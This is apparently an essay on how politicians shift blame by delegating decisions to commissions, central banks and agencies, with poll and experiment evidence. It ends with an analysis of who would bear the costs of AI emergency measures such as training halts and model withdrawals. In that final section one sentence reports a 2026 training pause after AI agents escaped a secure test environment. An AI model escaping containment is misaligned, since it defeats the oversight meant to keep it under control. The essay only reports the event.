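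These experiments compared reactions to the handover itself with reactions to direct action, so they did not measure whom people would blame for a later loss. They are more useful for judging whether voters resent a politician handing a decision to a commission. In Fox and Jordan's model, voters may suspect a politician who delegates without a good reason. If most people in the experiments had felt that suspicion, approval should have fallen. Miller and Reeves conclude that presidents can use commissions to appear active without provoking a backlash for inaction.

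Other research casts doubt on whether the public cares much about who controls an agency. *Presidential Administration and the Accountability Illusion* (Feinstein, 2025) challenged the Supreme Court's view that presidential control makes agencies more accountable to the people. Each of 5,387 Americans read one of 15 descriptions of a federal bank regulator considering a new rule, such as stricter limits on banks that finance polluters. They then rated how accountable the regulator was "to people like you" on a scale from 1 to 7.

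Some participants read that the president chose the regulator's leaders, could fire them for any reason, and had White House officials review its proposed rules. Others read dull facts, such as the address of its headquarters. The regulator scored 3.43 when participants read about all three presidential powers and 3.82 when they read the dull facts, the opposite of what the Court would predict. None of the three powers made a clear difference on its own. In a second study, Feinstein found that insulating the regulator from the president did not make it seem more accountable either.

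These results count against any theory in which ordinary people see an elected politician's control over an agency as their own means of controlling it. If they don't see it that way, their opinion of the politician may not change much when he or she gives up that control. But Feinstein's participants were rating an agency that had not yet decided anything. Someone who has just lost a job may care a great deal about who made the decision, even if they have never thought about how bank regulators are appointed.

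A more basic objection is that delegation cannot save legislators from much blame because they usually face so little. In *Accountability Claims in Constitutional Law* (2018), the published version of the draft review, Stephanopoulos argues that to hold politicians responsible at an election, voters must know what the politicians did, judge it, attribute responsibility for it, and vote accordingly. He concludes that these conditions typically aren't met, so forcing Congress to make more decisions itself would not make it much more accountable.

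In the 1990s, only about 12 percent of people could identify any bill their representative had voted on in the previous two years. In surveys between 1989 and 2009, about half, on average, knew which party controlled the House. One study found that 80 to 84 percent of important House votes from 1974 to 2000 had no effect on how well incumbents did at the next election. Delegating those decisions would not have spared legislators any punishment from voters.

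That leaves the other 16 to 20 percent. Stephanopoulos also cites research finding that House members who had supported health care reform, financial regulation or the economic stimulus did three to five percentage points worse in their districts in the 2010 election. Votes were more likely to matter when the media covered them heavily and Congress was closely divided. Legislators create special commissions for only a few decisions, presumably ones they expect to be unusually dangerous. We therefore can't infer much about the value of delegating those decisions from the finding that most votes are harmless.

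Presidents may find it harder than legislators to escape blame through delegation. Nyhan and Rhee (2021) compared experts' views of presidential power with those of the public in a five-wave survey covering two administrations. They argue that citizens simplify politics by treating the leader as the embodiment of the state, and give credit and blame accordingly. Stephanopoulos describes studies in which voters punished presidents for droughts, floods and shark attacks. Voters who blame presidents for such events may also blame them for the decisions of a legally independent commission. This tendency also protects legislators, because the president can attract blame that would otherwise reach Congress.

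### Leaders who accept the blame

Politicians who try to pass on blame may also do worse than those who accept it. *Pass the buck or the buck stops here* (Miller and Reeves, 2021) reports survey experiments on how people react after a crisis in which the government may be at fault. Some participants saw an elected executive, such as a governor or mayor, take responsibility, while others saw the executive blame somebody else. Executives who took responsibility kept more public support. Blaming others either made no difference or lowered people's opinion of the executive.

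Miller and Reeves attribute this to the impression of leadership that accepting blame creates. People may see a politician who takes responsibility as stronger or more capable, and this can outweigh the admission of fault. Accepting blame helps executives limit the damage from a crisis, but they do better still if no crisis happens.

This seriously challenges the advice that politicians should always avoid blame, but it applies less directly to commissions, because Miller and Reeves studied what executives say after something has gone wrong. A legislator who delegates in advance has already changed who makes the decision, and can leave reporters to explain this instead of personally accusing anyone. Hinterleitner and Sager similarly argued that arrangements made before a scandal are more believable than excuses made during one.

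The experiments also concerned leaders whom the public expects to take charge. A governor can show leadership by apologizing for a failed response to a storm. It is less clear what one of 435 representatives would gain by accepting responsibility for a base closure he or she had opposed. Legislators would probably do better to let the commission attract the blame, without looking too eager to pass it on. In the 1989 pay dispute, members of Congress did look too eager, and their attempt to avoid a vote became a scandal itself.

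### What decides how much blame moves

The independence of the body that receives the decision seems to matter a great deal. Heinkelmann-Wild et al. tested this by collecting 424 statements from seven newspapers about who was responsible for controversial European policies. During the euro crisis, governments at first bailed out indebted countries through funds they controlled. From July 2012 they relied more on the European Central Bank, which they cannot instruct and which had promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro.

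In the year after governments set up the first bailout funds, 62 percent of 112 statements blamed national governments and 8 percent blamed the bank. In the year after July 2012, 34 percent of 89 statements blamed governments and 43 percent blamed the bank. The total did not fall significantly, so most of the change came from blame shifting from governments to the bank. Some of the criticism of the bank came from governments themselves, including Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble. But a politician from a small opposition party, who might have been expected to attack the German government instead, also attacked the bank's actions.

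Heinkelmann-Wild et al. acknowledge that the crisis was also easing over this period, which could have affected whom people blamed. Their figures cover what politicians, experts and journalists said in the press, not what voters thought. Still, this is some of the best evidence that independence helps in real politics, because opponents had a strong incentive to keep blaming the government if they could do so convincingly.

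Independence may matter more in politics than in the laboratory experiments, where even powerless intermediaries drew blame away. Nobody in those games had an interest in explaining how little power the intermediary had, but journalists and rival candidates do. A sham commission might therefore protect legislators only until somebody exposed it, while an independent one could survive the scrutiny.

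It also helps politicians avoid blame if the public knows who made the decision. In Bertelli and Van Ryzin's *Heuristics and political accountability in complex governance* (2020), 1,105 American adults read about failures in two federal programs, small-business lending and agricultural inspection. Identifying a responsible administrator tended to shift blame away from the incumbent politician and make people more willing to vote for them. The results only partly supported the theory being tested, but they suggest that legislators should want a commission with well-known members, like the public figures who often lead such bodies.

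An obscure delegate can also help by reducing the total amount of blame. Heinkelmann-Wild et al. also studied the European Union's efforts to stop migrants crossing the Mediterranean. When governments began to rely on the Libyan coast guard in addition to the EU's own border agency, the number of statements assigning responsibility fell from 164 in one year to 59 in another, while governments' share of the blame stayed about the same. Such a drop would be hard to achieve with a base closure or any other loss that people at home can see.

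Party loyalty limits how much blame delegation can shift. After Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005, about three-fifths of Louisiana Democrats thought the Republican president, George W. Bush, was most to blame, according to one of the studies that Stephanopoulos reviews. Only about one-fifth of Republicans agreed, and Republicans were much more likely to blame the Democratic governor or mayor. The Trump administration used the term "Chinese virus" to shift blame for COVID-19 abroad. In an experiment on the pandemic, Porumbescu, Moynihan and colleagues (2020) similarly found that people's ratings of the administration depended on their own ideology.

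A commission is therefore unlikely to persuade a legislator's firmest opponents, and loyal supporters may not need persuading. It probably has the most effect on people without strong party attachments, and on supporters who have suffered a loss and want a reason to forgive their representative. This is a guess, because none of these experiments tested a commission on those groups separately.

Blame also depends on whether an opponent can connect the politician with the decision. In Normaltown, people who learned that politicians managed the streets blamed them 5.2 points more than people who learned nothing. Learning that a council unit was in charge did not reduce blame below the level among people who learned nothing, so telling voters about delegation did not help politicians whom nobody had accused of running the service.

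Experiments on federal agencies have produced a similar pattern. Ruder (2014), in *Institutional Design and the Attribution of Presidential Control*, studied how an agency's independence affects how much people blame the president. According to Stephanopoulos, telling people that the Federal Trade Commission was independent did not significantly change how responsible they held the president for its actions. In another of Ruder's experiments, people became much more likely to say that the president had a lot of responsibility after reading that the agency overseeing offshore oil drilling belonged to the Obama administration, which had approved several of its rules.

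So delegation may work mainly by denying opponents a damaging fact, such as a recorded vote to close the local base. But a challenger can look for another way to connect the incumbent to base closures, as John Thune's supporters did in 2004 with the appointment of commissioners.

A protest vote is also less useful if voters never hear of it. In a study that Stephanopoulos cites, 82 percent of people correctly stated how their representative had voted when the representative sided with the party, but only 42 percent did when the representative voted against it. People apparently relied on the party label when they didn't know the answer. A member who votes against a closure list that the party supports may have to work hard to make sure constituents know.

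## What happens when the cost falls on nearly everyone?

A base closure hurts a few towns, so most members of Congress can let it happen without upsetting voters at home. Higher interest rates or lower pensions hurt people in every district. Whether legislators need a commission for such decisions depends partly on how hard people fight a loss they share with almost everyone.

### Why broad losses often meet little resistance

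The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups are bad at defending their common interests. A successful campaign benefits even those who did nothing to help, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Economists call this free riding, and the temptation grows with the size of the group.

Suppose one rule costs 100 million households $20 each, and another costs four companies $500 million each. Each rule costs $2 billion in total. A household has little reason to spend an evening fighting the first rule, because it would save at most $20 and its efforts would hardly affect the result. Each company could sensibly spend $10 million on lobbyists if this raised the chance of defeating the second rule by just over 2 percentage points.

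The political scientist James Q. Wilson used the same idea to classify policies. According to The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012), he sorted them by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or diffuse, which gives four types of politics. The examples below come from a Stanford business school handout, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
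|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing tax loopholes) |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics (river and harbor projects) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

*Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) describes this as a way of classifying changes in policy, so the same military base can involve different types of politics at different times. Building an unneeded base is client politics, because one town gains and all taxpayers pay a little. Closing it is entrepreneurial politics, because the town loses heavily and somebody has to campaign for taxpayers who barely notice the savings.

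On this view, legislators need protection most when costs are concentrated. If a broad loss provokes no organized resistance, a legislator who delegates the decision gives up control to avoid very little political risk.

### When a broad loss becomes dangerous

Olson's argument is about organizing, which takes time and money. Voting takes little of either, and people can punish a government at the polls without joining a group. The opposition party also has reasons to remind them what they have lost. A broad loss is therefore dangerous to politicians if it is large enough for people to notice on their own, sudden enough for them to remember when it began, and easy to trace to a decision.

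British mortgages met all three conditions in 2022. The average rate on a two-year fixed mortgage rose from 2.34 percent in December 2021 to 4.24 percent at the start of September 2022, according to The Independent's *Ministers ‘blame Bank of England’ for soaring mortgage costs*. On an interest-only loan of £200,000, that adds £3,800 a year. Rates rose sharply again after the government announced a widely criticized "mini-budget" in late September. Homeowners who needed a new mortgage could see the increase without a lobby group pointing it out.

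People can also react strongly to a tiny loss if they resent whoever gains from it, as they did to the congressional pay raise of 1989. But large, sudden losses are a more general problem for politicians, because such losses can anger people even when nobody gains unfairly.

### A package that spares nobody

Under a disapproval rule, a package's survival depends on how many legislators' districts it doesn't hurt. If a package hurts 30 districts in a 435-member chamber like the House of Representatives, and all 30 members vote to reject it, they are still 188 votes short of a majority. The other 405 lose nothing at home by letting it stand, and as many as 187 of them could vote to reject it as a favor to colleagues without defeating it.

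Now suppose that the package hurts all 435 districts. If everyone votes, it survives only if at least 218 members value what it would achieve more than they fear the blame. A member might expect to gain 4 votes in every 100 at the next election because the package prevents a crisis, but to lose 6 for letting it stand. That member would vote to reject it. If the commission's involvement reduced the expected loss to 3, the same member would let it stand. A commission can therefore still make a difference, but it now has to protect hundreds of members from their own angry constituents.

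The president can change the threshold by promising to veto a rejection, because overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House. The table assumes that the Senate would do the same as the House and that members vote to reject the package unless they have a reason to let it stand.

| Package | Members who let it stand | Members who reject it | Result without a veto | Result with a veto |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
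| Hurts 30 districts | 405 | 30 | Survives | Survives |
| Hurts all 435, and 174 members accept the blame | 174 | 261 | Fails | Survives |
| Hurts all 435, and 144 members accept the blame | 144 | 291 | Fails | Fails |

With a veto, only 146 representatives have to accept the blame instead of 218. But the president then has to publicly overrule a majority of the House, and voters will easily see that the president was responsible.

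Protest votes also become more dangerous. With a veto protecting it, the package that hurts 30 districts could lose 259 of its 405 supporters to protest votes and still survive, while the broad package could lose only 28 of its 174. Members who privately want the broad package to survive will each hope that somebody else casts the unpopular vote for it, and if more than 28 of them vote against it, it fails.

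### When legislatures give up the final say

Mayer doubts that Congress would ever set up such a commission for a broad question. The base-closure commissions worked because members of Congress already agreed that some bases had to close and disagreed only about which ones. A commission can judge which of two air bases is less cost-effective, but it has no similar way to choose between public transit subsidies, student financial aid and a military pay raise.

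Mayer draws on the political scientist Mathew McCubbins, who observed that the broader an agent's responsibilities are, the less power Congress gives it. By the early 1990s, members had proposed copies of the base-closure process for many other issues, including Medicare (the federal health insurance program for older people), campaign finance, farm offices, Amtrak stations and "corporate welfare". None had produced significant results when Mayer wrote in 1999.

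If Congress can easily revisit a commission's decision, Mayer argues, responsibility for it returns to Congress. But if Congress can't revisit the decision, it may be stuck with one it finds completely unacceptable. The base-closure law addressed this problem by letting Congress reject a list of closures but making it very hard to do so. Members could tolerate the risk because the worst possible outcome was the loss of some bases. A commission with similar power over the whole budget could do far more damage.

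Mayer's argument is about how broad the question is, while Olson's and Wilson's are about how many people a decision burdens. The two often go together, but a central bank decides a fairly narrow question, where to set interest rates, and its decision affects almost everyone. The cases that follow are easier to compare if we keep the two separate.

### Automatic cuts, pensions and Medicare

In 1985 Congress tried to delegate budget cuts to a formula. The Gramm-Rudman law set targets for the federal deficit and imposed automatic spending cuts if Congress missed them. The columnist George Will objected that the cuts could treat subsidies for Amtrak, the passenger railroad, as equal in value to programs for babies with spina bifida.

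When members faced the cuts, they first postponed the targets by a few years, then left some programs out of the calculation, and finally allowed a larger deficit. Mayer calls the law a dismal failure, and saw signs of the same thing in 1999, when members struggled against the spending caps in a 1997 budget agreement.

Like a disapproval rule, Gramm-Rudman allowed a painful decision to take effect without a vote. But a majority in Congress could change the law at any time, and cuts to so many programs gave most members a reason to do so. Base-closure lists avoided this problem because each one hurt only a small minority of members. Gramm-Rudman also set its cuts by formula, so members had no commissioners to blame.

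The Greenspan Commission on Social Security ended in deadlock, and White House officials, congressional leaders and a few of the commissioners worked out the 1983 reforms in separate negotiations. Many people regard the commission as proof that such a body can handle decisions whose costs fall on nearly everyone, but Mayer calls this a myth.

The resulting law imposed broad costs. It brought forward increases in payroll taxes, taxed some retirees' benefits for the first time, and delayed a cost-of-living increase by six months. It also raised the retirement age, but so gradually that the change affected nobody for almost two decades. Congress had to vote for all this openly. Members got their protection mainly from the support of both Reagan and the Democratic Speaker of the House, Tip O'Neill, and from the long delay before some of the costs arrived. The commission didn't take the decision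 off their hands, but it helped by giving the negotiators somewhere to meet and a respectable name for their compromise.

Later attempts to repeat this success failed. A commission on benefit programs and taxes in 1995 and another on Medicare in 1999 both sent their ideas through the normal legislative process. The Senate voted 63 to 36 to set aside even a nonbinding resolution endorsing the 1995 commission's main ideas.

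In the Affordable Care Act of 2010, Congress created a powerful commission for Medicare, the 15-member Independent Payment Advisory Board. If the government's actuaries expected Medicare's spending per person to grow faster than a target, the board would have to propose savings. Its proposals would take effect unless Congress passed a substitute that saved as much, or three-fifths of the Senate voted to waive that requirement.

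Congress tried to limit the blame by forbidding the board to ration care, raise premiums or cut benefits. Most of the savings would therefore have come from doctors, drug companies and other suppliers, who were well organized and opposed the board. Other opponents told older voters that unelected officials would decide what care they received. President Obama never nominated any members, and Congress abolished the board in 2018 with support from both parties.

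This fits Mayer's prediction, but it is weak evidence about blame. Medicare's costs grew more slowly than expected, so the board was never needed and never cut anything. Its history does show that politicians can be attacked for creating a commission before it makes any decisions. The base-closure commissions avoided most such attacks, perhaps because few people outside the affected towns felt threatened by them.

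### Who took the blame for inflation?

Central banks are the clearest case of elected politicians permanently handing over decisions that can hurt many people. They can raise interest rates without anyone's permission, which makes mortgages more expensive and jobs scarcer. Alesina and Tabellini remark that politicians often use central banks as scapegoats when things turn out badly. Post-pandemic inflation, and the high interest rates that central banks used to fight it, tested how well this deflects blame.

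In October 2022 unnamed British cabinet ministers tried to shift blame to the Bank of England, telling a newspaper that it had been too slow to raise interest rates. But in a YouGov poll that The Independent reported at the time, 52 percent of voters blamed the government for rising mortgage costs and only 5 percent blamed the Bank. The government had just frightened the financial markets with its mini-budget, so voters had an obvious reason to blame it rather than the Bank.

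Opinion looked different the next summer, after the Bank had raised rates many more times. Ipsos (2023) asked 1,000 adults what had contributed "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to higher mortgage rates, and more people named the Bank's decisions than anything else on the list. Once inflation began to fall, pollsters asked who deserved credit. The Independent reported one such poll in August 2023, and Ipsos' *Do the public praise or blame Rishi Sunak and Jeremy Hunt*, about the prime minister and his finance minister, reported another in November.

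| Poll | Question | Government | Bank of England |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| YouGov, October 2022 | Who is to blame for mortgage costs? | 52% | 5% |
| Ipsos, June 2023 | What contributed to higher mortgage rates? | 74% | 81% |
| YouGov, August 2023 | What brought inflation down? | 8% | 17% |
| Ipsos, November 2023 | What contributed to falling inflation? | 46% | 60% |

The 74 percent figure is for the Conservative Party's economic policies, and the figure for Sunak's own decisions was 67 percent. Part of the change since 2022 may come from the questions, because Ipsos let people name as many causes as they liked.

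The Ipsos results also show why shifting blame is harder in politics than in Bartling and Fischbacher's laboratory game. Receivers in the game could take away a limited number of points, so punishing one player left fewer points for punishing the other. Voters have no such limit, and about three-quarters of the British public blamed the government's policies for mortgage rates even though four-fifths blamed the Bank.

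The Bank did lose public support. Garriga (2025), in *Public Confidence in the Bank of England*, tracked the percentage of people satisfied with how it set interest rates, minus the percentage dissatisfied. The difference averaged +23.9 points between 2009 and 2021, turned negative in the second quarter of 2022, and reached its lowest level on record in August 2023, when inflation was already falling. People who knew more about the Bank, including its independence from the government, tended to be more satisfied with it. This is only a correlation, but it gives politicians little reason to hope that voters will turn against the Bank if they learn that it sets interest rates.

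Americans held similar opinions. Morning Consult's *Amid Partisan Finger-Pointing on Inflation* (2022) reported that three in four voters surveyed in May 2022 believed the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had at least some control over inflation. About three in five still blamed the Biden administration's policies. In a June 2023 survey of more than 3,000 people, reported by Good Authority, the five causes that most people blamed "a lot" were large corporations, the pandemic, federal spending, supply chains and the price of foreign oil. The Federal Reserve was not among them. Almost 80 percent of Republicans blamed government spending a lot, compared with fewer than 40 percent of Democrats.

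Polls like these cannot show that inflation itself reduced support for the government, because people who dislike a president may also be quicker to complain about prices. Aytaç, McDowell and Steinberg (2025), in *Inflation and Incumbent Support*, avoided this problem by running an experiment in the week before the 2024 presidential election. They asked some Americans first how much prices had risen and then how they rated the Biden-Harris administration, and asked others the same questions in the opposite order. Being asked about prices first lowered the average rating from 4.7 to 4.2 out of 10.

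Democrats and independents accounted for the drop. Republicans did not react, probably because 63 percent of them already gave the lowest possible rating. The United States has a well-known independent central bank, yet a reminder of rising prices still hurt the party in power. The experiment could not test whether the damage would have been worse if the president had set interest rates himself.

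In election surveys from 38 countries between 1996 and 2016, growth and unemployment had less effect on support for governing parties where the central bank was more independent. This is some of the best evidence that delegation can blur responsibility for a broad loss. But a country's central bank rarely becomes much more or less independent, so it is hard to separate the effect of independence from other lasting differences between countries. Inflation was also low in most rich countries during those years, and voters may be less forgiving when it is higher.

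Governments may also gain from an independent central bank without shifting any blame to it. *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank* (Dziuda and Pflueger, 2026) describes voters who judge the government's competence by the level of unemployment, then choose between an incumbent they know and a challenger they don't. In this model, a central bank that is tough on inflation makes a mediocre incumbent look like the safer choice.

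Some invented numbers show how their equations work. Suppose a weak government keeps unemployment 1 percentage point above normal, while the central bank wants it 2 points below normal. The bank is tempted to create inflation to close this 3-point gap, but people expect it to, so prices rise and unemployment stays the same. If the bank cares equally about inflation and unemployment, inflation is 3 percent. If it cares three times as much about inflation, inflation is only 1 percent, so re-electing the weak government does less harm. The tougher bank also does less to cushion the economy if a challenger turns out unexpectedly bad, letting unemployment rise by three-quarters of the shock instead of half. Both effects give voters who dislike risk a reason to keep the incumbent.

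In data from 20 developed countries between 1980 and 1998, Dziuda and Pflueger found that leaders were more likely to win re-election when the central bank had a stronger legal duty to keep prices stable. A duty one standard deviation stronger went with a 7.5-point higher chance of re-election. They found a similar pattern when countries adopted the euro, but they say neither result proves cause and effect. If their explanation is right, politicians benefit because the bank does its job well, so a commission that did its job badly would not give them this advantage.

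Their model also explains why politicians attack central banks they chose to make independent. A government generally wants a tough central banker, but it wants lower interest rates just before an election. At least once, Reagan and his team pressed Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve chairman known for fighting inflation, not to raise interest rates before the 1982 midterm elections. But Reagan also publicly supported Volcker and reappointed him in 1983.

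### Governments and their experts in the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic hurt nearly everyone much faster than inflation did. Governments closed schools and businesses within days, and many cited expert advice. British ministers repeatedly said they were "following the science", but their scientists only gave advice, and ministers announced each lockdown themselves. Voters could therefore see who had made the decision, as they can when Congress votes on an advisory commission's proposals.

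Sweden came closer to real delegation. Its government agencies are unusually independent, and the Public Health Agency, rather than any politician, became the public face of the country's relatively relaxed pandemic policy. Many Swedes died in nursing homes during the first wave. Despite the agency's prominence, a commission of inquiry reported in December 2020 that the government and its predecessors were ultimately responsible for failures in elder care.

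Elections after the pandemic went badly for governments whatever role their experts had played. Fortune (2024) quotes a description of this as "a kind of electoral long COVID". But by 2024 voters had also lived through high inflation, and its effect is hard to separate from the pandemic's because the pandemic helped to cause it. In the British poll from November 2023, 79 percent of people said that the pandemic had contributed to the country's economic difficulties, and 68 percent said the same of Conservative economic policies. Many people evidently accepted that the government had been unlucky and blamed it anyway.

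### A bank bailout under European supervision

The most direct test of delegation and broad costs comes from Germany. In the summer of 2024, Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues showed 1,724 adults pairs of imaginary political parties (*Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany*, 2025). A randomly generated profile described each party's policies, whether it was in government, and how the economy was doing. It also described how far the European Union, rather than Germany, supervised banks, and whether taxpayers had paid to rescue any. Participants chose which party they supported more, or neither.

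Sadeh and colleagues report that a taxpayer-funded bailout reduced support for governing parties by 12 to 18 percent. They had expected a smaller drop when the EU supervised the banks, because the government could then share the blame. They found no such benefit, regardless of people's income, education or political views. They describe the drop as worse under EU supervision, but in their main test the difference could easily have been chance, so the safer conclusion is that delegation did not help.

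Delegation could hurt politicians in particular cases. Governing parties that opposed European integration lost more support after a bailout if the EU was supervising the banks, and the researchers estimated that the most hostile parties could lose half their support. Their supporters may have been angry that the party had gone along with giving power to an institution it claimed to oppose. Politicians who delegate to a body their own voters distrust can therefore give those voters another grievance.

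The study has two limitations. First, Germany's national bank supervisor is already formally independent of the government, so participants were largely comparing one form of delegation with another. Delegation might have looked more useful if they had compared EU supervision with direct control by ministers. Second, opposition parties also lost support after a bailout, and large governing parties lost less than other parties. Sadeh and colleagues interpret this as anger at the whole political class, which would be hard for any politician to pass on to someone else.

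The result seems to conflict with Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues' finding that once the European Central Bank took the lead in the euro crisis, newspapers quoted less blame of governments and more of the bank. But ordinary voters may not follow such changes as closely as journalists and politicians do. The bank had also made highly visible decisions, whereas the supervisor in the German experiment had only failed to prevent a problem.

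### Blaming a member and blaming a party

Voters can blame an individual legislator for a vote or the governing party for the state of the country. Arnold's theory of traceability mostly concerns the first kind of blame, which a commission is designed to prevent. Voters need only know who is in power to blame the governing party for high prices.

Florence Faucher told New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) that voters sometimes punish leaders they know are not primarily responsible. The elections of 2024 support this. Every governing party that faced a national election in a developed country that year lost vote share, for the first time in almost 120 years of records, according to a Financial Times analysis reported by VOA. Pew Research Center (2024) found that economic trouble was a consistent theme, though each country also had its own issues. Most of these countries had independent central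 banks.

Voters seem to react to what they can afford, whichever institution is responsible for it. Workers can notice that their pay buys less without knowing how any member of Congress voted. Riaño and Trebbi (2026), in *Do Voters Punish Inflation or Pay Cuts?*, compared prices, incomes and election results across American counties from 2021 to 2024. Falling real wages (wages adjusted for inflation) predicted Republican gains better than inflation did.

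The formula for expected vote loss can show the difference if we split the blame that reaches a member into a personal share and a party share. In the earlier invented example, a commission cut the member's loss from 5.4 votes in every 100 to 1.8. Suppose the 0.9 share of blame that followed an open vote consisted of a personal share of 0.8 and a party share of 0.1. The commission then reduced the personal share to 0.2 and left the party share at 0.1.

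Suppose that a broad measure hurts 90 percent of constituents, with a penalty of 0.1, and that the personal share is 0.4 and the party share 0.5. In an open vote, the member loses 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 8.1 votes in every 100. If the commission again removes three-quarters of the personal share, the member still loses 5.4, as many as were lost in the open vote in the first example. The loss remains this high because most of the blame for the broad measure comes through the party share, which doesn't depend on how the member voted.

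Party blame also discourages the opposition from cooperating. If voters blame the government for a broad loss, members of the minority party suffer little and may gain seats, so they have a strong incentive to vote against a commission's package and then campaign against the party that let it stand. In a closely divided House, the governing party would have to supply nearly all the votes to save the package, so the members who most needed the commission's protection would have to go on the record anyway.

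The two parties can prevent this by agreeing in advance to share the blame. After Reagan and O'Neill both endorsed the 1983 Social Security compromise, neither party could easily use it against the other. That protection came from their agreement, and they could have had it without a commission.

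## Who would bear the cost of an AI emergency measure?

An AI emergency measure is an order a government issues quickly, in response to a grave AI danger, to halt or restrict the training or use of AI systems or their supply of computing power. Such an order could hurt a few companies or most of the country, depending on what it stops, so legislators would not always need the same protection from blame.

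The table describes the first weeks of each of four measures. Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time, and data centers are the buildings full of computers that train and run them.

| Measure | Who loses first | When users would notice | Concentrated or broad costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to training new frontier models | AI companies and their investors | Months later, if at all | Concentrated |
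| Withdrawal of a model already in use | Everyone who uses that model | The same day | Broad, but mild if other models can replace it |
| Shutdown of data centers | Users of every service that runs in them | At once | Broad and possibly severe |
| Limits on chips or computing power | Chipmakers and AI companies | Gradually, through slower or more expensive service | Concentrated at first, broad later |

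The entry for withdrawing a model draws on a real case from June 2026. The costs of the other three measures have to be inferred from how AI companies operate.

### A training halt that few users would feel

AI companies train a model over weeks or months, then run copies of it for their customers. A training halt lets them keep running their existing models, so customers lose only future improvements, which they have never seen. Fortune reported on September 26, 2026 that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was pausing training for the second time after its AI agents escaped a secure test environment. Customers can still use ChatGPT during a pause like that.

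The companies and their suppliers have more to lose. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about $90 billion a year in an economy of roughly $30 trillion. The effect is small for such a large boom because most of the money pays for imports. The accompanying stock market boom brings the total gain to about 0.6 percent. A short halt would put little of this at risk, since companies also need data centers to run existing models.

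Losses from a long halt could spread through the financial markets. The Bank of England warned in late November that AI borrowing was adding to financial risks (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank said share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits. If a halt made investors doubt those profits, people who have never used a chatbot could lose money through their pension funds. Few of these people could trace the loss to the halt, because share prices fall for many reasons.

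In its first months, a training halt would badly hurt only the few districts where AI companies employ many people. Politically, it would therefore be more like a military base closure than a rise in mortgage rates.

### Two models withdrawn overnight

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to bar all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell on short notice which users were foreign, so it turned off both models for everyone.

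Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to the recall of Fable 5, a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fewer people than that had probably come to rely on it, because it had been available for only three days, according to TechSpot. Users could also switch to older Claude models, such as Opus 4.8, which Fortune (2026) reported were not affected.

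Some users still felt the loss immediately. A writer at ServeTheHome, a technology website, said the order had stopped a software project "in its tracks" because the older models were much less accurate at the work. Legion LegalTech, a small company in San Jose that builds AI tools for lawyers, sued the government. Its software team includes Canadians working from Canada, so the order applied to them directly (The Next Web, 2026). Legion claimed that every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. This claim is doubtful, since the company had managed without the model until three days earlier and its competitors had lost it too.

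A model that businesses had used for a year would be harder to replace. Anthropic has announced that the consulting company TCS will give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, and that another company, DXC, will build it into systems that banks and airlines rely on. If the government withdrew every version of Claude, it might also inconvenience airline passengers who had never heard of it.

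The government eased the order for some users after two weeks. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a second letter, dated June 26, that exempted "certain trusted partners" who used Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the approved organizations operated and defended critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt users of Fable 5. Exemptions like these make sense for safety, but they leave the burden on scattered customers who are poorly placed to lobby.

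On the same day, another AI company said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its newest models to only a small group of partners. Most of its customers had to wait for models they had never used, while Anthropic's customers had lost something they already had. Given voters' negativity bias, a government that fears blame should prefer to act before a model is released.

The June order was easy to trace to the government because Anthropic named the government in the first sentence of its public statement. Any company in this position has a strong reason to do the same, because its customers will otherwise blame it. But no member of Congress had voted for the order. The most obvious people to blame were the president and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter. Even they could reply that they had restricted only foreigners and that Anthropic had decided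 to cut off Americans.

### Data centers and chips

A shutdown of data centers could leave users with no other AI model to switch to. In June they could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's, but those models also run in data centers. Many data centers also host ordinary websites and business software, so the government would have to separate the AI computers from the rest or accept much wider damage.

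Suppose a shutdown hurts 60 percent of constituents, one in ten of them would stop supporting a member they held wholly responsible, and 90 percent of the blame reaches the member. The simple formula for expected vote loss then gives 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.054, or 5.4 votes in every 100. If a training halt hurts only 2 percent of constituents, but three times as badly, so that three in ten would withdraw their support, the member loses 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.0054, or about half a vote in every 100. These numbers are invented, but a shutdown would have to be far less painful than this to be as safe for a legislator as a training halt.

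The owners and employees of the data centers would also lose money. People who live near the data centers might be less upset than people who live near a closing military base. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centers had become a prominent issue in major political races by October 2026. A representative whose constituents object to the local data center might even claim credit for switching it off.

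Limits on chips would work much more slowly, because data centers would keep the chips they already have. As demand grew, companies would have to ration their computing power by raising prices, slowing their services or limiting how much each customer could use. Customers would notice, but could not easily tell whether the cause was a government rule, a surge of new users or a company's wish for higher profits. Chipmakers and cloud companies would know the cause and have the money to lobby against the limits.

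A sudden cap on the computing power used by existing models would be more noticeable. If companies had a fifth less, they would decide whether free users, paying customers or businesses suffered most, and would probably get some of the blame.

Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large", so a brief interruption might hurt the national economy less than one would expect from the number of users. A business that has reorganized its work around AI could still be hurt, because it would need time to go back.

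### Subscribers who sued over a slowdown

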